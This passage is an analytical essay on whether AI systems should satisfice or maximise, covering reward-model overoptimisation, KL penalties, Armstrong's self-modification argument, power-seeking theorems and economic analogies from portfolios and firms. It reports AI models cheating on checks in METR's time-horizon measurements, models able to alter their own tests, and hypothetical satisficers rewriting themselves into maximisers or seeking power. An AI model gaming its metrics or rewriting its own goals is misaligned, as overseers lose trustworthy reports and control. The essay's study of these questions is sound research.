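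The method in the bottom row selects the most familiar answer without using the reward model. It did better than the combined score on the two harder tests, and on BIG-Bench Hard the reward model's choices were right less than 2% of the time at 512. Here the reward model was such a poor proxy that dropping it gave the best results. But familiarity is also a proxy. In the examples that Yu and colleagues discuss, it favours short answers in the requested format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. It could also penalise a correct but original solution.

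Gui and colleagues, by contrast, found no such decline on GSM8K with 256 answers when their reward models were given the question. The two studies used different language models and reward models, so a developer can't assume that a number of answers that is safe for one pair is safe for another.

### Good enough on one measure, as much as possible on another

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's thresholds directly to language models. It describes SITAlign, a method that maximises one reward while keeping others above a minimum. In its main example, the model should be as helpful as possible while meeting a minimum standard of harmlessness.

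The idea came from a small experiment in which a reward model scored answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged how many answers in each range were harmless. More than 90% of answers scoring above −12 were harmless, so raising the score much further would add little safety. Up to one in ten answers above that threshold would still be harmful, which may be far too many for some uses.

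SITAlign applies the threshold while the model is writing. For each of the ten most likely next words or word pieces, it estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be. It gives harmlessness more weight if the expected score would otherwise fall below the threshold, and none if the score already meets it. A KL penalty keeps the choice close to the base model's. The threshold applies to an average over possible continuations, and SITAlign approximates the weights to save time, so an individual answer can still fall below the threshold.

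GPT-4 compared answers from SITAlign, and from a rival method that maximises a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, with a baseline's answers to a standard set of safety prompts. It rated SITAlign's answers at least as helpful as the baseline's more often than it did the rival's, by a reported margin of 22.3%. The rival scored higher on harmlessness. When humour replaced harmlessness as the second reward, SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness was about 10%.

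SITAlign achieves this gain by shifting optimisation pressure to the helpfulness reward, not by optimising less overall or using a better estimate. The helpfulness reward can still have errors that strong selection exploits, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce overoptimisation. The results support Simon's point that a chooser loses little by ignoring further gains on a measure once they stop mattering. They also weaken step 1 of the argument for weakness, because a threshold on one measure allowed a higher score on another.

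### Where hard optimisation has worked

The strongest evidence for maximising comes from problems whose answers a program can check. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, have improved a great deal through reinforcement learning on such problems. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. DAPO (2025) even drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to diverge far from the initial model.

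Even without this penalty, the widely used training algorithm PPO discourages large changes from one update to the next, as Gao and colleagues note. They set the explicit KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. But discouraging large updates only slows the model's movement away from its starting point, and doesn't limit how far it can eventually move.

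Success on checkable answers fits the earlier result that maximising does best when the proxy has few errors to exploit. If the designers want correct solutions to maths problems, a reward for correct solutions is very close to the true objective, and step 2 of the argument for weakness holds. Limiting optimisation here would mostly mean fewer correct answers, and a reliable checker can be more useful than any stopping rule.

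A checker can still accept a correct number that the model reached by faulty reasoning, or a program that passes its tests without doing what the user needs. The problem is more serious for programs, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs and the model may be able to change the tests. A designer can safely optimise a model harder when the checker covers more of the task.

### Why a KL penalty can fail to hold a capable model

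If the metric isn't reliable, developers might want to restore the KL penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty may not constrain a capable system. It compares the system with a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to behaviour that the person would never choose.

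Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the person starting a simple, harmful routine after some unusual event. Starting the routine then adds about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, to the KL divergence. Once the routine has begun, the predictor assigns a high probability to its continuing, so each further step adds almost nothing. A system that can earn enough reward from the routine would start it despite the initial increase, and it could look for or bring about an unusual event that makes that increase small.

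This failure comes from the predictor's uncertainty about the person and doesn't require the heavy-tailed errors assumed in the proof by Kwa and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues think current systems are too weak to show the full problem, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that it could matter in practice. Their argument covers penalties for departing from an imitator, and it leaves open whether limiting the amount of training or the number of answers would prevent the failure.

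### The gap in a frontier system

An AI system's score can be far from its real performance. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, though it considers neither figure robust.

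A customer who judged the model only by whether its work passed the checks would greatly overestimate what it can do honestly. Step 2 leaves out this gap between passing checks and doing the work honestly, and here it appears in a system far more capable than those in the controlled experiments. But METR's figures do not compare the model with a less heavily optimised version of itself, so they do not show that more optimisation caused the gap, or that less would have produced more honest work.

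Developers may also be able to reduce cheating without optimising less or correcting the reward. In recontextualization, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the model writes answers under instructions that discourage gaming the metric, then trains on those answers as if the instructions had allowed it. The model learns to answer honestly even when the prompt seems to permit cheating, and it games the metric less.

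## Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Step 3 of the argument for weakness is that a capable satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser, so only weak systems would remain satisficers. The claim comes from Armstrong's 2011 argument about utility, a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome.

### Armstrong's argument

1. A satisficer needs a plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
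2. In the same position, a maximiser of the same utility gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, because wherever the two decide differently, the maximiser's choice has more.
3. So a satisficer that can reach its threshold at all can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser.
4. This is easy for a system that can rewrite its own code, whereas its other plans may be complicated.

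Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers have written very good rules against every version of this move. He allowed an exception to premise 2 when other agents punish a system for being a maximiser.

His example is the paperclip maker with a target of nine. Suppose it has a machine that makes ten paperclips 95% of the time and otherwise jams. Running the machine yields 9.5 paperclips in expectation. Rewriting itself as a maximiser that builds factories might yield a million. Both plans meet the target, so the satisficer's rule treats them as equally acceptable.

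Premise 4 fails in this case. Once the system knows about the machine, running it is simpler than rewriting itself first. The rewrite makes more sense when the system has no plan yet, because a maximiser can be expected to reach nine even if the system doesn't know how. But the maximiser would still have to find a plan, and would search for longer than a satisficer because it looks for the best one. Premise 2 assumes that it has enough time for this. In Russo and Van Roy's bandit problem, the learner that kept looking for the best arm earned less than the one that settled for a good arm.

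The exception for punishment helps less than one might expect. If people switched off the rewritten system 99% of the time, and it made a million paperclips when they did not, rewriting would still yield an expected 10,000 paperclips.

#### A case where the rewrite is needed

One reader of Armstrong's argument described a satisficer on a game show, again with a target of nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, but it gets ten if it refuses them. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable offer takes the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and so expects 9, which means the satisficer would meet its target by becoming a maximiser but not by staying a satisficer.

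The case depends on a demanding target, since no strategy can average more than nine. With a target of 8.5, the satisficer could stay as it was. Even with the higher target, it could make a smaller change and decide before the toss to refuse the first offer. Armstrong noted that satisficers that choose whole strategies in advance would often behave like maximisers anyway. An aspiration-based agent needs no rewrite, because it would raise its target to ten after winning the toss.

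### What the rule permits and what it prefers

Outside such cases, Armstrong's argument shows only that a satisficer *may* become a maximiser. He explains why in a later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*. Given two plans, a maximiser picks whichever has the higher expected utility. A satisficer rates plans only as "enough" or "not enough", so it rates the maximiser's pick at least as high as the other plan, but often no higher. A satisficer can therefore always accept the maximiser's choice, but it seldom has to.

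A satisficer's freedom to become a maximiser still matters, because the change is hard to reverse. A maximiser has no reason to turn back into a satisficer if that would lower its expected utility. Suppose a satisficer picks a plan at random each day from all the acceptable ones, and one in 1,000 of these involves becoming a maximiser. The chance that it has become one is 63% after 1,000 days and 95% after 3,000. If it instead tries simple, familiar plans first and stops at the first acceptable one, it may never consider becoming a maximiser.

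### Capping the utility instead

Some critics objected that Armstrong's satisficer is not what most people mean by the word. It aims for a set level of *expected* utility, which a tiny chance of an enormous gain can meet. The critics had in mind a system whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips, so an enormous gain is worth no more to it than nine paperclips. Armstrong had set this design aside as just a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

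| Plan | Expected paperclips | Satisficer with a target of nine | Expected utility if capped at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten, with a 90% chance of success | 9 | Accepts | 8.1 |
| The same with a recount, 99% | 9.9 | Accepts | 8.91 |
| The same with guards and spare factories, 99.9999% | 9.99999 | Accepts | 8.99999 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of ten million | 10 | Accepts | 0.000009 |

An uncapped maximiser takes the gamble in the last row, and a capped maximiser takes the plan with guards and spare factories. The satisficer may take any of the four options. A capped maximiser has good reason not to turn itself into an uncapped one, which would gamble away the nine paperclips, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to the capped maximiser, but it is already a maximiser.

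A cap also doesn't limit how many resources the system uses, as with the system that kept recounting its paperclips. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 10% and each further check halves it. The first check adds 0.45 to the expected utility, the second 0.225, and the tenth about 0.0009. If each check also reduced utility by 0.01, the system would stop after six. The cap works only if the utility counts the loss of everything the system might use up. A metric that omits some of these losses has the same flaw as one that omits goods.

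A threshold on probability avoids both problems. A system that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of making nine paperclips rejects the gamble and needs no further checks once a plan reaches 99%. But it may still rewrite itself as a maximiser if the new system would very probably make nine.

### Too many acceptable plans

In 2015 Armstrong moved away from the claim that satisficers "want" to become maximisers. He argued that the real problem is that the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine what it does beyond meeting its target. In his example, a system needs an expected utility of only 0.5, and in one minute it will be able to press a button that makes one paperclip, which is enough. Until then it can do anything, as long as the button still gets pressed.

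The satisficer could turn itself into a paperclip maximiser or into a device that only presses the button. It could also become a maximiser of something unrelated. Armstrong argues that for nearly any quantity, either a system that maximises it or one that minimises it would press the button. The satisficer could also send out a second system to remake the universe, and then press the button itself.

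This weakens the 2011 argument, because becoming a *paperclip* maximiser is only one of a vast number of acceptable changes. It doesn't make satisficers safer, since many of the other changes are just as bad. Designers also can't solve the problem by locking the system's code, because an orchard robot that needs 100 apples could build a second robot that maximises the harvest. The second robot would keep picking after the first had its apples.

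### Agents that don't become maximisers

Armstrong's later post describes agents that he thinks generally avoid this change. Like aspiration-based agents, these agents aim for an expected utility within a range. He argues from a small example in which three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent aims for an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action becomes unavailable by chance, and the agent chooses between the other two.

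There are three possible pairs and two choices in each, so the agent has eight fixed strategies. Their averages are 1.67, 3.33, 3.33, 5, 5, 6.67, 6.67 and 8.33, and only the two that average 5 are acceptable. One picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other makes the opposite choices. Both are cyclic, so no maximiser with a fixed ranking of the three actions would follow either. The agent therefore can't adopt such a ranking and be sure of ending up in its range.

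One gap in the argument is that the utility of Armstrong's maximisers depends only on which action they take. A utility that also depends on which pair of actions was available could reward exactly these circular choices, so a maximiser of that utility would be an acceptable successor.

Like an aspiration-based agent, this agent can meet its target by extreme means if it tosses a coin. With a fair coin, it becomes a maximiser of the original utility half the time (averaging 8.33), which it was supposed to avoid, and a minimiser otherwise (averaging 1.67), for an overall average of 5. Armstrong concedes that his design doesn't rule out mixing an extreme strategy with an inefficient one. His example therefore supports the narrower claim that such an agent can't become an ordinary maximiser with probability 1 if the maximiser's average lies outside its range.

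The agent also may not stay as it is. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, the same two circular strategies still average 5. But an agent that waits to see which pair it gets may have to choose between 0 and 4, so it can't get more than 4. It does better to commit to a strategy beforehand, which changes how it decides. In a discussion of the post, Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to turn into something else very fast.

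The agent can even benefit from ignorance if it can't commit to a strategy beforehand. If it doesn't know what each action is worth and picks blindly, it averages 5, whereas knowing the values could leave it with the pair 0 and 4. This is a weakness in a system that has to learn, though the agent can avoid it by fixing its strategy before it learns anything.

### Decision theories that advise against themselves

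Philosophers have asked a related question about decision theories, the rules that determine which options are rational. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a theory self-recommending if using it is permissible by its own standards, and self-undermining otherwise. He argues that a self-undermining theory can't be correct, because using the correct theory could never be irrational. Expected utility theory, which requires choosing an option with the highest expected utility, is self-recommending, but many of its rivals are self-undermining.

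*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) gives a simple example of how a theory can fail. An investor has an 11% chance of facing a choice between a safe £1 million and a risky investment that pays £5 million with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. She has to leave instructions for her broker.

In one version, she gets £1 million if the choice doesn't come up. The safe instruction then guarantees her £1 million, while the risky one leaves a 1% chance of getting nothing, and many people prefer the safe one. In another version, she gets nothing if the choice doesn't come up. The safe instruction then gives her an 11% chance of £1 million and the risky one a 10% chance of £5 million, and many people prefer the risky one. The investment itself is the same in both versions, so if she shares both preferences and also has a firm preference about the investment,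 in one version she will tell the broker to do the opposite of what she would do herself.

Such conflicts arise for any theory that violates the independence principle. Under this principle, an option that is better than another stays better when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions.

#### Does the result apply to satisficers?

Pettigrew's draft tests theories for people who are sensitive to risk, have imprecise probabilities or have no probabilities at all. It doesn't test satisficing, but one can apply the same test to a satisficer that accepts any option above a threshold and takes the best one if none qualifies. Always taking the best option is consistent with this rule, and no other strategy has a higher expected utility. A satisficer that uses its rule to choose among strategies therefore never rejects all the strategies that are consistent with the rule.

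But a satisficing rule can reject in advance some of the choices it would later permit. In the game show, the rule permits taking either nine or ten paperclips after a win, yet before the toss it rejects the strategy of taking nine. Pettigrew and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about popular theories for imprecise probabilities, which the 2023 draft had judged more harshly. These theories don't reject themselves outright, but they often reject choosing at random among the options they permit, and they often require strategies that agree with expected utility theory.

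So the result does not force satisficers to become maximisers, though maximising is the one strategy that a satisficer's rule is sure to permit. Passing the test also says little in favour of such a lenient rule, since, as Pettigrew points out, a theory that permits everything recommends itself too. Fullhart, in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that self-defeat is not a sufficient reason to reject a theory. The debate is about which theory is rational, and failing the test will not cause an AI system to change its code.

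### Satisficers and power

A satisficer might be dangerous without ever becoming a maximiser. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider satisficers that pick with equal probability among all outcomes whose expected utility reaches a threshold. They prove that these satisficers tend to seek power, meaning that they tend to keep their options open.

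In their example, Pac-Man can go left into a ghost and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. The table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival under three rules. Both satisficers have a threshold of 3. The one in the last column is like Simon's. It takes the first acceptable outcome it considers, and here it considers the ghost first.

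| Value of dying | Maximiser | Satisficer that picks at random | Satisficer that considers the ghost first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The maximiser and the random satisficer both survive two thirds of the time on average, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive. Lowering the satisficer's threshold doesn't change this, even when every outcome qualifies. The tendency to survive therefore doesn't require hard optimisation.

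The general theorem is that if surviving leads to n times as many outcomes as dying, then at least n times as many ways of assigning the utilities favour survival as favour death. Ties count for neither side. In the example, two of the six assignments make the random satisficer more likely to survive than to die, none makes it more likely to die, and four are ties, where survival and death are equally likely.

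The result covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. It also requires that the larger set of outcomes contain copies of the smaller one, so that their utilities can be swapped without changing anything else. The theorem doesn't cover the satisficer in the last column, because its choice depends on the order in which it searches. It also doesn't cover a satisficer that picks the least disruptive acceptable plan, because disruption is separate from expected utility. Designers can therefore avoid the result, but only by making the choice depend on something besides the threshold.

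The theorem also treats every assignment of utilities as equally relevant, but designers choose goals for a reason, and few would program a robot to value its own destruction. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that such theorems don't establish the kind of power-seeking that would threaten humanity.

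### What it costs to forbid maximising

None of these arguments shows that a satisficer must be weak. If a target is hard to reach, a satisficer may use any method a maximiser would. It may also use maximisation as a tool, such as by running a program to find the shortest route through the orchard, and remain a satisficer afterwards. Step 3 depends on the stronger claim that capable satisficers *will* change, which follows only if the target is very demanding or if the way they choose among acceptable plans leads them to the rewrite. The evidence consists of proofs and invented examples, and none of the works describes a real system that made the change.

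The same freedom undermines the case for satisficers as a safe design, because a threshold alone doesn't rule out any method of reaching it. A designer can forbid the system to rewrite itself or build maximisers, and can tell it to prefer plans that change little. How much these restrictions weaken the system depends on the target. An orchard robot that needs 100 apples is unaffected if it can pick them all from the low branches. If it needs 250 and could get them harmlessly only by building a better harvesting machine that maximises its yield, the ban makes it fail. The designer then has to lower the target or permit the machine, which would also need a rule for when to stop.

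## Whether maximisers win in competition

Even if a satisficer never rewrites itself, its developers can replace it with a maximiser. Step 4 of the argument for weakness is that competition will push them to do this, because customers choose the system that gets more done and developers build what customers choose.

### Why developers might choose maximisers

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument about tool AIs and agent AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only answers questions or recommends actions, and a person decides what to do. An agent AI acts by itself. Gwern expects customers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", for three main reasons.

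- People are slow. If a person's decision takes up half the time of each share trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading.
- Agents learn better, because they can choose which data to look at, how long to think and what to try next. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo's self-play.
- An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose just to give an answer.

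Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the same commercial reason for current work on agents, that it makes business sense and users want it.

But an agent need not be a maximiser, as the orchard robot with a target of 100 apples shows. A tool can be one, such as a route planner that searches for the highest-scoring route but only shows it to the driver. The argument about speed therefore supports only autonomy, not maximising. The argument about learning is more relevant, since agents usually learn from rewards. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The third argument resembles step 1, because a maximiser can copy a satisficer whenever that brings the highest score, but this guarantees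 only a higher score.

Gwern also points out that people want to find a particular photo, not to get a good score on an image-recognition test. This supports the main reply to step 4. If customers pay for results, a maximiser has a commercial advantage only while its higher score brings better results.

### When buyers can't see the results

Buyers can easily tell whether a navigation system got them to their destination. Rare failures, for example, are much harder to observe. Suppose one system earns its owner €110 a day but causes a loss of €50,000 on one day in 1,000, so it earns €60 a day on average. Another earns a steady €100. In a 30-day trial, 97% of buyers see no disaster and prefer the first system. After 1,000 days, 63% of the first system's owners have had at least one disaster. If 1,000 buyers of that system share their experience, they will probably see about 30 disasters in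 the first month.

The harm can also fall on someone other than the buyer. The farmer who buys the orchard robot gets all 400 apples, and the neighbour bears the loss. Even a fully informed farmer might then prefer the maximiser, unless the law makes the farmer pay for the damage.

Sometimes the buyer can't judge the work even after receiving it. A customer without legal training may not notice a bad clause in a contract, and a security hole in a program may stay hidden for years. A system trained to get high ratings from such customers could get them by producing work that looks good but isn't.

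Competition therefore favours whatever buyers can observe and have to pay for. This doesn't establish whether maximisers also produce better results, but economists have compared optimisation with simpler rules in several settings where they could measure the outcome.

### Optimised portfolios and equal shares

An investor with 25 assets can put 4% of the money into each. A more sophisticated method, mean-variance optimisation, uses past data to estimate each asset's average return and risk and how the assets move together, then calculates the best trade-off between return and risk. For 25 assets, this requires 350 estimates.

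*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 models, namely the standard mean-variance method and extensions meant to reduce estimation error. It used seven historical datasets and tested each portfolio on returns not used to choose it. None of the models consistently beat the equal split on return relative to risk, the risk-free return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required. Estimation errors more than offset the gain from optimal diversification.

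They also calculated that with 25 assets, the optimising methods would need more than 250 years (3,000 months) of data to beat equal shares. A popular version of this claim gives about 500 years for 50 funds, but Collins finds in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the academic evidence behind it is less clear-cut.

A simple case shows why optimisation needs so much data. Suppose two unrelated assets each have yearly returns with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The optimiser estimates the difference between their average returns and puts more money into the one that seems better. Splitting the money equally amounts to assuming that the difference is zero. In the standard model, the loss from a wrong split grows with the square of the error in the assumed difference. The optimiser therefore beats an equal split on average only if the true difference is larger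 than the typical error of its estimate. That error is 8.9 points after ten years of data and 2 points after 200 years, so if the true difference is 2 points a year, the optimiser needs 200 years of data just to match an equal split.

Better estimates can restore the optimiser's advantage. In the example, an investor who shrinks the estimated difference towards zero by the right amount beats both methods on average. This is the same remedy as for the optimizer's curse, and the investor still maximises. The trade magazine Benefits Canada argues that investing in equal shares means ignoring essential knowledge about investments, and that optimisers can do better with inputs that reflect current market conditions.

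Several researchers, including Tu and Zhou (2011) and Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), claim to have found optimised rules that beat equal shares. But Li warns that results from a few datasets may depend on which ones the researcher picked, and so tests 13 such rules on many datasets. In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (2024), Gelmini and Uberti repeat the original comparison with the same strategies and conclude that equal shares are still hard to beat.

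The equal-shares rule isn't a satisficing rule, because it has no threshold. It competes well because it doesn't use unreliable estimates, and its advantage should shrink as the estimates improve.

### Choosing a target that can survive errors

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, use a target to protect a decision against errors in the data. Suppose a company wants to keep its costs low. It first finds the lowest average cost that any decision would have had in its past records, then accepts a somewhat higher cost as its target, τ. Among the decisions that would have met this target, it chooses the one whose cost rises least if the future differs from the records. Formally, it looks for the decision x with the smallest k that satisfies this condition for every probability distribution P:

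expected cost of x under P − τ ≤ k × Δ(P, P̂)

Here P̂ is the distribution in the records and Δ is the distance between the two distributions. Long and colleagues mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the recorded outcomes must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The number k measures fragility. If k is 0.5, the expected cost can exceed the target by at most half the distance.

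An investor's target is a minimum return. Long and colleagues prove that k then depends only on the largest share of the portfolio, because the worst error falls entirely on the largest investment. In the table, three stocks averaged returns of 4%, 6% and 11% in the past, and the investor sets no separate limit on risk. The last column gives the return if the third stock's true average is only 1%.

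| Target return | Share in each stock | Largest share | Return if the third stock earns 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 3.7% |
| 8.5% | 0%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 9% | 0%, 40%, 60% | 60% | 3.0% |
| 11% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

Any target up to 7% leads to equal shares. Long and colleagues prove that the same holds for any target that equal shares would have met in the past, as long as equal shares also stays within the investor's risk limit. Only an investor with a higher target has to rely on differences between the estimates.

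One test of robust satisficing used ten simulated stocks, of which the more profitable were also the riskier. The investor saw 30 past returns for each stock and wanted the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to be at most 10% of the capital. On 10,000 new samples, the portfolio that maximised past returns within this limit lost an average of 25% in the worst 5% of cases, though it could still earn a high average return. The test also included robust optimisation, which protects against the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the past returns. For the same average return, robust satisficing often had smaller losses in the worst cases than robust optimisation. With 300 past returns and a loose limit on risk, the two methods did about equally well.

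A second test involved a company that supplied 20 shops. It could order stock in advance for 10 per unit, move stock between shops or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. When only five past records of demand were available, the plan that would have cost least on those records did poorly on 10,000 new samples. Both robust methods had lower costs, especially in bad cases, and robust satisficing had the lowest.

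These tests were simulations with invented distributions, and Long and colleagues don't rule out that robust optimisation does better on other problems. The results also depend on choosing a sensible target, although performance changed only gradually as the target changed. The method still involves maximisation, since it finds the lowest past cost to set the target and then minimises fragility. It gives up the last bit of the estimated score, which in these tests was mostly an artefact of having little data.

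### A bet that favours the player

A rule can also lose in competition by maximising the right quantity over the wrong period. Suppose a player can bet repeatedly that a coin will come up heads, which it does 60% of the time. Each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. Each euro staked gains 20 cents on average, so staking everything every time maximises expected wealth. But the first tails ruins the player, and the chance of at least one tails in ten bets is 99.4%.

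In 1956, the physicist John Kelly worked out how to stake a fixed share of one's wealth so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. If the player stakes a share f, the average growth rate per bet is

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

Wealth typically grows fastest at f = 0.2, by about 2% per bet. The table shows the results after 100 bets. The average is over all possible sequences of wins and losses, while the typical result is what the player has after 60 wins and 40 losses.

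| Share staked | Average wealth | Typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €724 | €450 |
| 20% | €5,050 | €749 |
| 40% | €220,000 | €78 |
| 100% | €8.3 billion | €0 |

The enormous average in the last row comes from a single possibility, 100 wins in a row, which has a chance of less than one in 10^22. In a population of players who follow different rules, those who stake 20% will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money.

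The player who stakes 20% also maximises, in this case the expected logarithm of wealth, so the example doesn't show that maximisers lose to non-maximisers. It does show that a player can choose the wrong thing to maximise. It also shows that there is room for error around the best stake, since any stake between 10% and 30% gives at least 73% of the highest growth rate.

A player rarely knows the exact odds, though. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) studies people who act on an estimated probability as if it were exact. Suppose the true chance is still 60%, but before each bet the player estimates either 50% or 70%, equally often. The stake under Kelly's formula is then either nothing or 40% of the player's money, and after 100 bets the player typically has €88 of the original €100 left. A player who always stakes half as much typically has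 €274. Maximising growth according to the estimate therefore typically leaves a player with less than betting more cautiously, although a player who knew how unreliable the estimates were could correct them and do better than both.

### Which firms survive

Economists have long used competition to justify the assumption that firms maximise profits. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behaving as if they maximised profits will prosper and grow, while others lose resources. If this is right, competition might similarly favour AI systems that maximise.

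Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion in a model where earnings vary by chance. A firm can keep its earnings as a reserve or pay them out to investors, and it goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. A profit-maximising firm maximises the expected total of its future payments to investors, with later payments counting for less. Extra capital brings diminishing returns, so beyond some level an extra euro is worth more to investors if the firm pays it out than if the firm keeps it. The firm therefore pays out everything above that level, and sooner or later a long enough run of losses will use up its limited reserve and bankrupt it.

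Firms that do not maximise profit can survive forever. Suppose a firm earns €10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of €20 million, and investors discount later payments by 5% a year. To maximise profit, the firm would keep at most €84 million in reserve. If it instead starts with €84 million and pays out only €5 million a year, it has an 88% chance of never going bankrupt, because its reserve tends to grow.

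Dutta and Radner also show that firms that don't maximise profits can attract money if investors don't demand the highest return any firm could offer. If new firms are diverse enough, practically all the firms left after a long time will be of this kind, even if new firms keep entering the market.

The profit-maximising firm in the example eventually fails, but it lasts about 120 years on average. At a discount rate of 1%, it would keep up to €152 million and last about 4,000 years. It also serves its investors best by their own standard. The result holds only if firms can't raise new money in a crisis. It shows that maximising profit and surviving are different goals, but it isn't evidence against a firm that maximises its chance of survival.

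In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) find that maximisers do win under other conditions. In their main model, firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn, they know future prices, and bad luck can't bankrupt them. If two firms have equally patient owners and one consistently earns a higher return, that firm drives the other out, but this can take a long time. If two firms start with equal capital, reinvest everything and earn 6% and 5% a year, the firm earning 6% has 72% of their combined capital after 100 years and 99% after 500.

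Investors can change this outcome. If they all have correct expectations, they never fund a firm that doesn't maximise profits. But if they disagree and can't trade on every possible event, those with wrong beliefs may keep funding such firms and even grow richer doing it. So when AI companies depend on investors, the investors' beliefs may decide which designs survive, before customers have judged the results.

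### Which investors survive

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, ask which investors keep their wealth in the long run. They begin with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible future event. Survival in these markets depends only on investors' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on how much they dislike risk. Among equally patient investors, those who learn from evidence by the rules of probability, and did not rule out the truth from the start, have the advantage.

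Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One investor puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails, while another thinks the coin is fair and splits his money evenly. They trade at the same prices and reinvest everything. After 100 tosses, she typically has 7.5 times as much as he does. This advantage disappears if she spends about 2% more of her wealth than he does after each toss, so a more patient investor, who spends less, can keep up despite having wrong beliefs.

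These conclusions may fail in incomplete markets. Later work by Blume and Easley shows that even in complete markets, the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient. The investors in these models all maximise their own expected utility, so the results show that accurate beliefs matter a great deal in competition among maximisers, but not how maximisers fare against satisficers.

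### Firms and AI systems

None of the studies of portfolios, firms and investors involves AI systems that compete for customers, so they apply to step 4 only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for estimation error. A system that chooses shares, stock levels or maintenance schedules from a few noisy records faces the same problem as the investor, and a simpler rule may give the customer better financial results. A system that can check millions of answers has much better information, so optimising is likely to give it a competitive advantage.

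The argument from survival applies less well to AI systems than to firms. A firm that goes bankrupt is gone, but a developer can restart a failed AI system, repair it or sell a new version. Developers also copy successful systems at once, without waiting for them to grow by reinvesting as a firm would. Selection among AI systems therefore depends mostly on what developers and their customers notice, and much less on which systems last longest.

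Copying a system also changes the repeated bet. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, divides the money among them, lets each stake its full share on a separate coin, and pools the results after each round. Total wealth then grows by about 20% per round, give or take 3 percentage points, so maximising expected wealth is also close to the best policy for growth. But if all the copies bet on the same coin, perhaps because they share a flaw, a single loss ruins the developer. Identical systems may well fail together, and a developer who has only seen them fail one at a time would take too much risk.
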